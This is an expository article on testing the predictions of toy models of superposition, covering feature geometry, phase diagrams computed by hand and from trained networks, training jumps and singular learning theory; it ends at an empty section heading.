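# Checking the predictions of toy models of superposition against trained networks

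## The toy model and the predictions drawn from it

Toy models of superposition are very small neural networks that researchers train on artificial data to study how a network can hold more pieces of information than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard introduced them in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They used the networks' behaviour to predict when pieces of information will share a dimension in trained networks in general, what geometric shapes the sharing produces, and what errors it causes. Checking these predictions in a language model takes some care because nobody has a list of what there is to represent, whereas in a toy network the experimenter decides this in advance.

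### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers, its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. The output of a layer with m neurons is therefore a point in an m-dimensional space. Networks would be much easier to interpret if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, and some neurons do. For example, certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, gives the example of a neuron that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which seem to have nothing relevant in common. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues observe that monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large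 language models.

Features are properties of the input that a network may represent. A more precise definition is hard to give. Elhage and colleagues tentatively define them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. They also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has the direction W_i and takes the value x_i on some input, it adds x_i W_i to the activations, and the activation vector is the sum of these contributions. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction runs along one axis.

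An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use such slightly overlapping directions to represent more features than they have neurons. Some neurons must then help represent several features, which makes them polysemantic. The overlap also causes interference, because when one feature is active, a readout along an overlapping direction picks up a false signal. How much this interference matters depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. Most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature for him would rarely be active and would rarely interfere with other features.

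Polysemantic neurons are suggestive evidence for this hypothesis but don't prove it, as the blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that shows why. If two features sit on two separate neurons and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back restores the original arrangement.

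### The data, the network and the loss

To show superposition directly, Elhage and colleagues needed data whose features they knew, so they generated synthetic data. Each input is a vector x of n numbers, and each number is a feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The probability that it is active is the density, p = 1 − S. In the basic setup, all features have the same sparsity and are independent of one another. The choice of a uniform distribution was arbitrary, and Elhage and colleagues remark that an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

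The network has to squeeze the n features through m hidden dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction W_i of feature i. The ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. This is the ReLU output model. Training adjusts W and the bias b, a vector with one number per feature, to minimise a weighted squared error over the data:

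L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The experimenter sets the weight I_i, which is the importance of feature i. The weights reflect that some features help a real network far more than others.

The decoder uses the transpose of W instead of a second matrix. If the columns of W were perpendicular and of unit length, W^T would undo W exactly, so it is a reasonable decoder when the columns are close to that. Reusing W also makes it clear which hidden direction belongs to which feature. If the network does not represent a feature at all, a positive bias can supply the best constant guess, which is the feature's average value (p/2 for this data). A negative bias can push a small false signal below zero, so that the ReLU outputs zero.

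Writing out one coordinate of the output, much as Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) do in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, separates the true signal from the rest:

x′_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The sum over the other features is the interference. Its coefficients all appear in the n-by-n matrix W^T W, so that matrix is the natural thing to inspect after training. A feature with a dedicated dimension has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere in its row and column. A dropped feature has only zeros in its row and column. Two features that interfere have a nonzero entry where the row of one meets the column of the other.

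The smallest demonstration has five features of different importance and two hidden dimensions. With dense data, the trained network represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it represents four features as two antipodal pairs. The features in each pair share one dimension and point in opposite directions. At 90 percent sparsity, it represents all five features, arranged as a pentagon.

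### Feature benefit and interference

None of this happens if one removes the ReLU. The linear model, x′ = W^T W x + b, keeps the m most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse the data. It is performing what amounts to principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the few directions that preserve most of the variation in a dataset. To see why a single nonlinearity makes such a difference, Elhage and colleagues adapted a result about linear networks and wrote the linear model's loss, approximately, as two competing terms:

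L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first term, called feature benefit, shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The other term, interference, grows whenever two directions overlap, whether the overlap is positive or negative.

Two equally important features in one hidden dimension illustrate the trade-off between feature benefit and interference. W is then a pair of numbers. Dropping one feature, W = [1, 0], adds 1 to the loss through the feature-benefit term and nothing through interference. Storing both as an antipodal pair, W = [1, −1], adds nothing through the feature-benefit term but 2 through interference. No other weights do better than dropping a feature, because with both importances set to 1, the loss is 1 + (1 − s)², where s is the sum of the two squared weights, and this is never below 1. In general, the linear model never achieves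 a lower loss by representing more features than it has dimensions.

For the ReLU output model the authors grouped inputs by how many features are active at once:

L = (1 − S)^n L_n + … + (1 − S) S^(n−1) L_1 + S^n L_0

L_k collects the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the last two terms dominate. With five features at 99 percent sparsity, for instance, inputs with exactly one active feature are about fifty times as common as inputs with two or more. L_0, the loss on the empty input, only penalises positive biases, so the interesting term is L_1. Setting the active feature's value to 1 for simplicity, it reads:

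L_1 = Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

L_1 has the same form as before, except that the overlap W_j · W_i is now inside a ReLU. If the overlap is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU returns zero and the interference adds nothing to the loss. With W = [1, −1], when only feature 1 is active, the readout for feature 2 is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct value, 0. The model recovers both features perfectly, so L_1 is zero, whereas it stayed at 1 in the linear model.

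Positive overlap still causes some error. In a regular pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, and each neighbour leaks about 31 percent of its value into the feature's readout. A negative bias can cancel the leak, but it also lowers the readout when the feature is active, so reducing one error increases the other.

Negative interference causes no error only while the feature receiving it is inactive, so superposition depends on interfering features rarely being active together. Suppose the two features of an antipodal pair take the values 0.8 and 0.3 on the same input. They partly cancel in their shared dimension, leaving 0.5, and the network outputs 0.5 and 0. Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which three features lie at 120 degrees from one another in a plane. A ReLU with no bias recovers the value of any one of them exactly when it is active alone. But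 if all three are active with equal values, their contributions sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish the resulting hidden vector from that of an empty input.

### A definition that excludes dropped features

Superposition is usually described as having more features than dimensions, which leaves open which features count. Elhage and colleagues at one point offer the formal test that a representation exhibits superposition if W^T W is not invertible, but taken literally, this test doesn't work. With n input features and m hidden dimensions, W^T W is an n-by-n matrix of rank at most m, so it is singular whenever n is larger than m, whatever the network has learned. For example, suppose a network with three input features and two hidden dimensions keeps two features perpendicular and drops the third. Its W^T W has 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is singular even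 though the network has no superposition.

The count has to run over the features that a network actually represents. In their experiments the authors do this: they look at the length ‖W_i‖, which is near 1 for a represented feature and near 0 for a dropped one, and separately at how far the other directions project onto W_i. Length alone is still a weak criterion, since a direction can be present while the value along it is hopelessly scrambled. Prieto and colleagues therefore put two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set. And a single decoder must recover every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance, where the score for feature i is

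R_i² = 1 − (mean squared error on feature i) / (variance of feature i).

Shi and colleagues note that a set of m or fewer features can meet both conditions, so the definition also needs a condition on the number of features. The predictions concern superposition in which a network represents more recoverable features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

Whether a feature counts as recoverable depends on the decoder. For two independent binary features stored as an antipodal pair, Shi and colleagues calculate that a ReLU decoder scores 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that each feature is on. This is about 0.95 when p is 5 percent. The best linear decoder scores exactly one half for every p, so someone who tested this network with only a linear readout could easily conclude that it had represented neither feature properly.

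### The predictions

Several claims follow from the toy models that one could find to be false in some other network:

- As sparsity and relative importance vary, a feature is either dropped, placed in superposition or given a dimension of its own, and the best arrangement switches abruptly from one regime to another. A map of these regimes is a phase diagram. A smooth drift between regimes would count against the prediction.
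- Features of equal importance and sparsity settle into particular regular shapes, such as antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each feature then takes up a characteristic fraction of a dimension, one half in the case of a pair.
- Superposition causes errors of a predictable kind. Their size follows from the overlaps W_i · W_j, they grow when several features are active together, and trained networks should favour negative overlaps over positive ones. The authors also expected superposition to make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs that somebody has altered slightly in order to cause a mistake.
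- As features become sparser, neurons change from monosemantic to polysemantic, and at intermediate sparsity one network contains both kinds.
- During training, features jump between arrangements, and the loss drops suddenly as they do.

The claim about neurons needs a different network. In the ReLU output model, rotating the hidden space and W together leaves the outputs unchanged, so no axis in that space is special and it makes little sense to ask what a single hidden neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which singles out the axes. One of these versions had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires the hidden ReLU.

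*Toy Models of Superposition* presents some of these predictions more confidently than others. It says that superposition itself and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are likely to generalise to real networks, and that the link to adversarial examples perhaps is too. It calls the geometry and the training dynamics "much more uncertain". It describes the shapes as almost "too elegant to be true" and says there is a good chance that they are at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model. The paper describes this ranking as intuition, supported mainly by the fact that its predictions about neurons agreed with what people had already seen in image classifiers and language models.

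That ranking leaves out the abrupt regime changes, which is a little odd given how much the authors rely on them. They argue that if superposition is a phase with a sharp boundary, every network may have some regime with no superposition, and they see this as a reason to hope that researchers could one day get rid of it.

### Three levels of test

A check can mean different things depending on the network examined. The most modest check is to retrain the same model on the same kind of data. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, did this before or soon after publication, writing their own code from a draft of the paper, and Elhage and colleagues published their comments alongside the paper. Agreement rules out bugs and lucky runs, but it cannot show that the result holds outside the model's assumptions, because every replication shares them.

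A more demanding check is to train a different network whose features are still known. This can show whether a result is a general property of networks or an accident of the original setup, and the experimenter can still compare the learned weights with the true features. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, changed the activation function to simplify the mathematics and again found that some features were ignored, some had a full dimension and some shared dimensions. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, added a layer to vary the number of neurons separately from the number of features. Because they knew which features were useful for the task, they could measure directly how polysemantic each neuron was. Prieto and colleagues replaced the synthetic data with text. Their inputs record which of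 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia, so each word is a known feature, but the words co-occur as they do in actual writing. They call the standard account of superposition incomplete for correlated features like these, because interference between related words can help the reconstruction as well as harm it.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with, so researchers have to estimate the features' directions, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each of the first network's activation vectors as a weighted sum of learned directions. There are usually many more of these directions than neurons in the original layer. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so only a few are active on any input. Researchers then treat the learned directions as estimates of the features.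 In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a sparse autoencoder trained on synthetic data recovered the true features almost exactly. Their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive.

A test at this level checks the prediction and the estimate together. Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can score well on the usual evaluations while splitting one feature into several. They also cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones. Experimenters set sparsity and importance by hand in a toy model but have to estimate them in a language model, and Elhage and colleagues listed how to do so as an open question. If a researcher finds no pentagons among the learned directions of a language model, the features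 may not form pentagons, or the autoencoder may have split, merged or missed some features.

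## Training the networks and choosing among runs

Most predictions from the toy model concern the weights with the lowest possible loss, but an experiment only yields the weights that training had reached when it stopped. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It can end at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss but a very different set of weights would. So if the theory predicts a hexagon and the trained network contains a pentagon, either the theory is wrong or the run did not reach the lowest possible loss.

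*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for the loss of a model with six equally important features and two hidden dimensions, in the limit of extreme sparsity, where one feature is active on each input. Each dropped feature adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss, because it is the active one on a sixth of the inputs and its squared value averages one third. A square arrangement, which drops two features, has a loss of 0.111, while a regular pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a regular hexagon 0.048. The hexagon has the lowest loss, but Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon during training.

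Elhage and colleagues remark in passing that models will not embed six independent features as a hexagon. A hexagon may not be the best solution at whatever sparsity they had in mind, or it may be the best but training tends to stop at a different one.

The easiest way to tell the two explanations apart is to set the weights to their predicted values by hand and compute the loss. If it is lower than the trained network's loss, training fell short of the best solution and the prediction may still be right. If the trained network's loss is lower, the prediction is wrong. This comparison is fair only if the predicted arrangement has its best column lengths and biases. By Chen and colleagues' formula, a hexagon with columns of length 1 and zero biases has a loss of 0.167, which is worse than the square's. Its loss falls to 0.048 when the columns have length 1.32 and the biases are −0.62. It also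 helps to score every candidate on the same large sample. With five features at 99 percent sparsity, about 95 percent of inputs are all zeros, so the loss on a small batch is mostly noise.

### How many runs, and which to keep

Elhage and colleagues chose among runs differently in different experiments. For their phase diagram of two features in one dimension, they trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. For a small network with ten features, five neurons and a ReLU on its hidden layer, they trained 1000 networks per setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss. The typical solutions were often similar to the best one, but by looking only at the best, they could see that the optimal weights kept the same pattern over whole ranges of sparsity.

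They also fitted networks with two hidden dimensions several times each and kept the best fit. They warn anyone reimplementing the work that two dimensions are much harder to optimise than three, but don't explain why. A plausible reason is that features on a circle can only pass each other by briefly pointing in the same direction, which causes a lot of interference, whereas features on a sphere can go around each other.

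The number of runs needed depends on how often training finds the best solution. If a fraction q of runs find it, the probability that at least one of R runs does is 1 − (1 − q)^R. When q is 1 percent, this probability is about 10 percent for 10 runs and nearly 100 percent for 1000.

q can change across a phase diagram. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for two features in one dimension, without the bias. He found two distinct minima for some combinations of sparsity and importance. He notes that near a boundary between regimes, the better minimum can have a considerably smaller basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training leads to that minimum. A fixed number of runs is therefore least reliable close to the boundaries, where one has to test whether the switch between regimes is abrupt.

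Averaging can also make a sharp boundary in the diagram look gradual. Suppose six of the nine remaining networks represent the second feature with length 1 and the other three drop it. The average length is 0.67, although none of the networks represents the feature with that length. If the proportion of networks that drop the feature changes gradually across the diagram, the average does too. Discarding the single worst run doesn't prevent this when several runs have failed.

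A blurred boundary can also be real. McGrath found that in one part of the diagram, the best weights change continuously with sparsity, and he attributes the blurry region in the published diagram to this. A histogram of the individual lengths would distinguish this continuous change from a mixture of solutions, which would give two clusters instead of one.

Averaging over the features of a single network can mislead in the same way. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 features of equal importance and sparsity, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow networks, the features still split into a group with lengths near zero and a group with lengths of order 1. They therefore looked at the whole distribution of lengths and defined the transition to full representation as the width at which its two peaks merge. They could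 predict the loss quite well while treating the overlaps between features as random noise, which suggests that the exact arrangement a run settles into matters less in networks of this size.

Keeping only the run with the lowest loss avoids blurring different solutions together, and it is the right choice for studying the best solution. But it discards evidence about what training usually produces, and predictions about trained networks are partly about that. Plotting every run preserves both kinds of information. Elhage and colleagues did this for five features in two dimensions. Four were active on 5 percent of inputs, and they varied how often the fifth was active. Some runs ended in a pentagon, and others in two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped. When they plotted each run's loss against the fifth feature's frequency, the two geometries formed separate curves, which cross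 where that feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others.

The failed runs make this plot informative because they show each geometry's loss even where another geometry does better. The best runs alone would have shown only the lowest curve at each point. With the failed runs included, the plot shows two curves crossing and the lowest loss passing from one to the other, which is direct evidence for an abrupt change.

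### Aligning solutions before comparing them

Two runs can find the same solution and still look different. A pentagon may end up at any angle, because rotating W doesn't change the outputs. In one dimension, [1, −1] and [−1, 1] are the same antipodal pair, but averaging them gives [0, 0], which represents neither feature. Comparing W^T W avoids this problem, since rotation doesn't affect it. Elhage and colleagues also rotated and flipped their two-dimensional solutions into a common position before plotting them together.

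Features with equal importance and sparsity are interchangeable, so two pentagons may differ only in which feature sits at which corner. To measure how far apart two solutions were, Chen and colleagues rotated each until one column lay along the horizontal axis, then renumbered the columns anticlockwise. They took the smallest distance over all choices of the starting column and added the number of biases that were positive in one solution but not in the other. Renumbering would be a mistake when features differ in importance, because the prediction then includes which feature the network drops.

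Some differences that remain after alignment don't matter either. A network with six features can arrange five columns in a pentagon and have a sixth column of visible length, with a bias so negative that the output for that feature is always zero. Counting the nonzero columns would give six represented features instead of five. Chen and colleagues classified solutions automatically by counting the corners of the outline around the columns. They acknowledged that this sometimes went wrong and checked examples from each cluster by eye.

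### Jumps during training

Stopping a run too early can also give the wrong result, and in toy models a flat loss curve is poor evidence that training has finished. Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension it occupies, in a network whose features all ended up in antipodal pairs. During training, some features jumped suddenly between dimensionalities and swapped places with others. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Stopping between the jumps would have given different dimensionalities from the final ones.

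"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes an experiment with six features in three dimensions, split into two groups of three whose members always occurred together. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and corresponding to a simple geometric change. The network first learned a linear solution like that of principal component analysis and later arranged the features as an octahedron. Other runs took different routes, which the paper attributes to the shape the features were closest to at the end of an earlier stage.

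"Toy Models of Superposition" suggests that the smooth loss curves of larger models may consist of many small jumps like those in the toy models. McGrath suggests that the jumps are moves from one minimum to another. In 2022 there was little evidence for either idea beyond a few small examples, and the paper calls its discussion of training a brief detour.

To examine the jumps more closely, Chen and colleagues generated 1000 training examples with six features in two dimensions. They started each run near a square, with a little random noise, so that it would pass through poor solutions first. In a typical run, one of the four features in the square initially had such a negative bias that it never produced an output. The network then moved to a square with four working features, and then to a pentagon. The loss stayed nearly flat at each arrangement and dropped between them. Only about a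 quarter of 30 random seeds showed a jump, although each run went through the training data 4500 times.

These arrangements are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Chen and colleagues proved that in two hidden dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if the lengths and biases are right and there are enough features. For six features, they catalogued 18 families of critical points, many of them squares with different combinations of dropped and unresponsive features. The plateaus in their training runs matched this catalogue. The gradient is tiny near a critical point, so a network can stay there for a long time even if it could reach a better arrangement.

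### Training paths and the Bayesian posterior

To explain the order of the jumps, Chen and colleagues turned to singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights compute the same function. A Bayesian analysis produces the posterior, a probability distribution over all possible weights given the training examples. With N examples, the probability near an arrangement depends on its free energy, which is approximately

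F = N L + λ log N + c

where L is the arrangement's loss, λ measures its complexity and c is a constant that the authors attribute mainly to the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. The arrangement with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. Since N grows much faster than log N, simple arrangements win when there are few examples and arrangements with low loss win when there are many.

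The complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient, is easy to calculate for the pentagon and the hexagon. It is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights changes the loss. In a pentagon, the sixth feature's column and bias can vary somewhat without any effect, which gives three free numbers. The hexagon pins all three down, so λ rises by 3/2, from 7 to 8.5. The loss falls by 0.02055 and the constant rises by about 2.75, so the two free energies are equal when

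0.02055 N = 1.5 log N + 2.75

which gives N = 601. Chen and colleagues then drew samples from the posterior, using ten datasets for each value of N, and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. This is close agreement for a formula that strictly holds only as N goes to infinity. Below 400 examples many samples were hard to classify, and the authors advise against reading much into the comparison there.

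Training paths resemble the posterior in one respect. Both move from simple arrangements with high loss to complex ones with low loss, gradient descent as training continues and the posterior as the number of examples grows. During training, the loss falls in steps while the estimated λ rises in steps, a pattern called "opposing staircases". The same general relationship appeared in 400 further runs that started from posterior samples.

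With 1000 examples, the posterior puts most of its probability on hexagons, but no training run on that many examples went from a pentagon to a hexagon. An arrangement's posterior probability doesn't depend on whether a path of small downhill steps leads to it from another arrangement, while gradient descent needs such a path or enough random noise to cross a barrier. Chen and colleagues allow that this change may occur with a low probability at each training step.

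For this reason the paper's main conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, claims that every jump in training corresponds to a change in which of two arrangements the posterior favours at some number of examples N, but does not claim the converse. The analysis supports this for all but two of the observed jumps. Those two are inconclusive because the crossing would come at such small N that slight changes in λ or c could remove it. If one ignores the constants, any jump that lowers the loss has a Bayesian counterpart exactly when λ rises. The test therefore depends heavily on the estimates of λ, some of which were negative even though the true value cannot be. According to the paper, the estimates were still in the correct order.

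Sampling from the posterior doesn't avoid the problem of local minima either. With 4000 examples, most sampling chains started near a pentagon and rarely left it. The proportion of hexagons in the results mostly reflected how many chains had started near a hexagon, so a researcher using the sampler to find the best solution would also need many starting points.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 60 toy models to test whether free energy also predicts the timing of the jumps, with the time between jumps depending exponentially on the change in free energy. He smoothed each loss curve and counted a jump wherever one segment accounted for at least 10 percent of the total decrease. The fitted line sloped upward with this method but downward with a cruder one that skipped the smoothing, and he called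 the experiment inconclusive. A claim about jumps needs a definition of a jump fixed in advance, and preferably a second definition to check the result against.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects as a central open question. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) gives evidence that superposition need not produce learning in stages. It studies a related student network that receives its features through a random embedding. Without superposition, the student learns features in descending order of importance, but with superposition it learns all 1024 in parallel. This model differs too much from the ReLU output model to contradict the jumps seen there, but the result makes it risky to assume that every smooth loss curve hides a series of jumps.

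### What the 2022 replications covered

The three groups that wrote their own code from the draft each reproduced a different set of results. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced all the plots in the sections that demonstrate superposition and map its phases, and the plot for the geometry of identical features. He also found that the phase diagrams depend on the activation function. McGrath reproduced the experiments in the same two sections and found a solution that the paper had missed. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI produced plots similar to those for the basic results, the feature dimensionalities and the jumps during training, "with very little fuss".

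At publication, three groups had independently replicated the basic demonstration of superposition, two had replicated the phase diagrams, and one had replicated the jumps. None of them reported repeating two experiments that had relied heavily on choosing among runs: the one with 1000 networks per setting and the one that separated the loss curves of pentagons and antipodal pairs.

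## Computing phase diagrams and comparing them with trained networks

Drawing a phase diagram requires finding the weights with the lowest expected loss at every combination of density and importance. With two features and one hidden dimension, one can do this by hand and then compare the result with a map made from trained networks.

Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second, the "extra" feature, importance I. Each is active with probability p and then takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. W is a pair of numbers [w_1, w_2]. Without biases, the outputs are

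x′_1 = ReLU(w_1² x_1 + w_1 w_2 x_2)

x′_2 = ReLU(w_1 w_2 x_1 + w_2² x_2)

Elhage and colleagues considered three natural choices of weights: [1, 0], which drops the extra feature; [0, 1], which drops the first feature; and [1, −1], which stores both as an antipodal pair.

### Four candidates and their losses

The square of a uniform value averages 1/3, so a feature's square averages p/3 once the zeros are counted. With W = [1, 0], the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and outputs 0 for the extra one, so the expected loss is Ip/3. With W = [0, 1], the expected loss is p/3.

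The antipodal pair outputs ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). These outputs are correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². In that case the larger value is reduced by the smaller one and the smaller value becomes zero, so both errors equal the smaller value. The square of the smaller of two uniform numbers averages 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

The pair therefore beats dropping the extra feature when p is below 2I/(1 + I), and dropping the first feature when p is below 2/(1 + I). At p = 0.5, the features should share the dimension when I is between 1/3 and 3. At I = 1, both boundaries reach p = 1, so comparing only these three candidates predicts sharing at every density below 1, even at p = 0.99, where the two features are almost always active together and the pair almost always makes errors. This strange prediction suggests that the comparison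 is missing a candidate.

The missing candidate gives both features the same weight, 1/√2. Both outputs are then (x_1 + x_2)/2, so each is wrong by half the difference between the two values. Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, and the features are independent, so their squared difference averages twice that variance. The mean squared error on each feature is a quarter of this average, or p/6 − p²/8.

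| Weights | Result | Expected loss | Loss at I = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | extra feature dropped | Ip/3 | p/3 |
| [0, 1] | first feature dropped | p/3 | p/3 |
| [1, −1] | antipodal pair | (1 + I)p²/6 | p²/3 |
| [1/√2, 1/√2] | both outputs equal | (1 + I)(p/6 − p²/8) | p/3 − p²/4 |

At I = 1, the fourth candidate (equal weights) always has a lower loss than dropping a feature, and it has a lower loss than the antipodal pair when p is above 4/7, or about 0.571. The losses for equal weights and the antipodal pair both contain the factor 1 + I, so the boundary between them stays at 4/7 for every importance. Dropping the extra feature is better than equal weights when I is below (4 − 3p)/(4 + 3p), which is 0.4 at p = 4/7 and 1/7 at p = 1.

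McGrath found this solution by calculating the loss for arbitrary weights. He represented inactive features by a spike of probability at zero, and replaced each ReLU by restricting the integral to inputs for which its argument is positive. This made the integrals solvable, so he could plot the loss over all pairs of weights and read off the minima. When both features were dense and important, the minimum lay near equal weights of 1/√2. He called this the "confused feature" regime. The two outputs are identical there, so they don't distinguish one feature from the other. Elhage and colleagues replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution without correlated features.

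The solution makes sense because the model has no bias. Without one, a network that drops a feature outputs zero for it, which is a poor guess because dense features average well above zero. With equal weights, both outputs at least have the right average.

### Adding biases and freeing the weights

The ReLU output model does have biases, so a network that drops the extra feature can output its average, p/2, instead of zero. This reduces the loss from Ip/3 to I times the variance, I(p/3 − p²/4), which at I = 1 equals the loss of the equal-weights solution. For any other importance, dropping the less important feature gives a lower loss, because the equal-weights solution multiplies the same variance by (1 + I)/2, which is larger than the smaller of I and 1. With biases, the equal-weights solution therefore no longer has an advantage. The boundary at I = 1 stays at p = 4/7, but on its dense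 side the network now drops a feature.

For I up to 1, the boundary between the pair and dropping the extra feature becomes p = 4I/(2 + 5I). It meets its mirror image at I = 1, p = 4/7, a triple point where three regimes touch. With the original three candidates and no biases, the triple point is at p = 1, on the edge of the diagram. The predicted diagram thus depends a good deal on which candidates one considers and whether one sets their biases sensibly.

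The candidates also have fixed lengths, which trained networks don't. At I = 1, the antipodal pair does slightly better with longer weights, because its outputs are too small whenever both features are active. For a pair [a, −a] without biases, the best length satisfies

a² = (8 − 5p) / (8 − 6p)

Optimizing the length of the weights moves the boundary between the two solutions from p = 4/7 (0.571) to p = 0.582. Only the solution with a pair of opposite weights improves, because equal weights of 1/√2 already have the best length. At p = 4/7, the best squared weight for the opposite pair is 1.125 rather than 1.

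Biases help the pair more than length does. At p = 0.6 and I = 1, a pair with unit weights and zero biases has a loss of 0.120, compared with 0.110 for a network that drops one feature and outputs that feature's average. A bias of 0.14 on both outputs lowers the pair's loss to 0.104. So even 4/7 only approximates the boundary expected in the trained model, and sharing should extend to somewhat denser features.

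If the features differ in importance, the best weights change with the density. With I = 0.1, no biases and a first weight of 1, the best second weight is about −0.93 at p = 0.1 and about −0.86 at p = 0.15. On the other side of the boundary, a second weight of exactly zero is never optimal without a bias, because a small positive weight w_2 lowers the loss by roughly I p² w_2/2. McGrath likewise observed that the true minima often resemble the original candidates but have different exact values.

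### The two trained diagrams

Elhage and colleagues made a phase diagram from trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the extra feature from 0.1 to 10 on one axis and the density from 1 to 0.01 on the other. They coloured each point by the extra feature's length and its overlap with the other feature. The diagram has three regimes. The network does not represent the extra feature when it is unimportant and dense, gives it the whole dimension when it is important and dense, and stores it in superposition when the features are sparse. Superposition occurs over a wider range of importances as the features become sparser.

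The theoretical diagram, which shows which of the three candidates has the lowest loss at each point, has the same arrangement. Elhage and colleagues call the change between regimes first-order, a term from physics, because two loss functions cross at the boundary and the slope of the lowest loss jumps there.

That argument is weaker evidence for an abrupt change than it looks, because a map built from a short list of fixed weights can only change abruptly. The list has nothing between [1, 0] and [1, −1]. The trained networks and McGrath's exact loss give more direct evidence about whether the best weights jump when they can take any value. In his analysis, the switch between the antipodal pair and the confused solution appears to be discontinuous, but the change is continuous in the blurred area near the triple point. Together, these findings support abrupt switches along only part of the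 boundary.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions, where the first two have importance 1. They compared four candidates, which the same arithmetic covers if the weights have unit length and there are no biases:

- dropping the extra feature costs Ip/3;
- dropping one of the others costs p/3;
- pairing the extra feature with one of the others costs (1 + I)p²/6;
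- pairing the other two and giving the extra feature its own dimension costs p²/3.

For densities below 1, dropping one of the first two features is never the best choice. The network should drop the extra feature when p is above 2I/(1 + I), as before. Otherwise, the extra feature should share a dimension with one of the first two if I is below 1, and have its own dimension while the first two share the other if I is above 1. In this model an important feature gets its own dimension even when the data is very sparse, whereas with a single dimension, sparse features of similar importance always share it. The trained diagram again showed what Elhage and colleagues took to be a real phase change between strategies.

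The theoretical version of this second diagram leaves out one solution, and the paper says so. All three features could share both dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. This arrangement is exact when one feature is active. When two are active, each output loses up to half of the other feature's value. Working through the cases with two and three active features gives an expected loss of

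(2 + I)(p²/8 + p³/24)

At I = 1, the triangle's loss is 3p²/8 + p³/8, compared with p²/3 for a pair and a separate feature. At every other importance, the triangle's loss also exceeds that of the better of the two pairings, so leaving the triangle out did no harm, at least for unit-length weights without biases. But leaving the equal-weights solution out of the smaller diagram does matter in a model without biases.

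### Changing the feature values or the loss

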